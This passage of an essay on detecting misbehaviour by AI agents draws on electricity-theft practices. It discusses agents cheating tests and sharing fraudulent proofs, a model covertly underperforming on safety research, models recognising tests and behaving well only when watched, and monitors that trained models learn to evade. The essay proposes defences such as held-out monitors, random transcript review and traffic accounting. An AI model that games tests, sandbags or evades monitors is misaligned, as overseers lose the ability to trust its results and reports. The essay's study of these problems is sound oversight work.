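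These results come mainly from one OpenAI model and from tasks where honest work could never pass. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Real incidents resemble the spread of cheating in the experiments but are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that found fraudulent proofs in a shared library, which stored every accepted proof automatically. In the Hugging Face incident, agents shared methods on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have encouraged the cheating without starting it.

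When a monitor confirms a cheat, it makes sense to check the agents that had read the cheat. At the rates in the network experiment, these checks would find about 22 times as many cheats per agent as checks on other agents. The developer would still need to check some of the other agents at random to avoid a feedback loop.

### Which electricity practices apply

Utilities can keep an old detector unchanged to check on a new one. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is a monitor whose results never affect training. If a monitor used in training flags far less than before while the separate one doesn't, the model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor. The two need to work differently, perhaps with one checking the model's reasoning and the other its actions, because a model that learns to pass one text monitor may also pass a similar one.

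Keeping a monitor separate from training takes discipline, because a developer can select for evasion even if the monitor's output never enters the reward. This happens, for example, when a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. The safer response to a flag is often to fix whatever allowed cheating to be rewarded, such as a faulty test.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* makes a more hopeful case for training against detectors. It argues that detection methods that prove robust under adversarial pressure could help make models honest as well as catch dishonest ones. That would be valuable, but the developer would still need another check, unaffected by the training, to know that the detector still worked.

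Random review carries over more directly. Vaid used a small version of it, in which language models read every submission his detector had flagged and a random 10% of the rest, without knowing which experimental condition each came from. The detector's precision was 78% in the first experiment and, after he revised it, at least 99% in the next six.

A developer could likewise review a random sample of its agents' transcripts. If reviewers read 5,000 and found serious misbehaviour in five, the estimated rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.23%. Privacy is less of an obstacle when the transcripts come from the developer's own internal work. But agents produce far too much text for people to read without help from AI, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own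 models. An AI reviewer built this way could share the blind spots of the agent it reviews.

Reviewers also can't find what a transcript doesn't contain, just as meter readings can't show power that goes around the meter, so developers need to check outcomes that the model doesn't report. For software, they can run tests that the agent never sees, and Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes them. They can also record all the network traffic leaving an agent's sandbox and subtract the traffic that the agent's logged actions explain, which is a better check than any available for detecting misuse. Any remainder needs an explanation, like energy that leaves a substation but is never billed.

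Some misbehaviour has no such total. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a finding that the model did worse on safety research than it could have and did not disclose this. A poor result looks the same whether a model is holding back or has reached its limit. Developers can compare a model's safety research with its other research of similar difficulty, but they have to judge how difficult each task is.

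### Whether a model can recognise a check

All these tests could mislead if a capable model can tell when it is being tested, and there is good evidence that models sometimes can. UK AISI reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Apollo Research jointly studied training methods meant to reduce covert deception and found signs that the models had recognised the tests, which cast doubt on the results.

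Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of real tasks, recognises a share *q* of staged ones and always behaves well when it does. The staged tests will show a rate of

(1 − *q*) × *b*.

If *b* is 2% and *q* is 90%, the tests show 0.2%. Running more staged tests doesn't help, because the error doesn't depend on sample size.

One response is to check real work after the model has finished it. If reviewers choose transcripts at random afterwards, the model can't tell from a task whether its transcript will be chosen. A model might still behave well because it knows that reviewers could read any transcript, but then the review has prevented the misbehaviour. A later review can't undo harm, so it suits frequent small violations better than a single disastrous one.

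Another reply is to use a tool that reads what the model is computing. Henry argues that a model that behaves differently when watched defeats testing, but doesn't obviously defeat such a tool. If the tool could also identify the 90% of staged tests that the model had recognised, researchers could measure misbehaviour in the remaining 10%. This works only if the tool is accurate and the unrecognised tests resemble real tasks.

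Independent evaluators could test these replies from inside a company. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators check whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect an agent acting without authorisation, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Coverage is the easiest of the three to check, and it failed in the Hugging Face incident.
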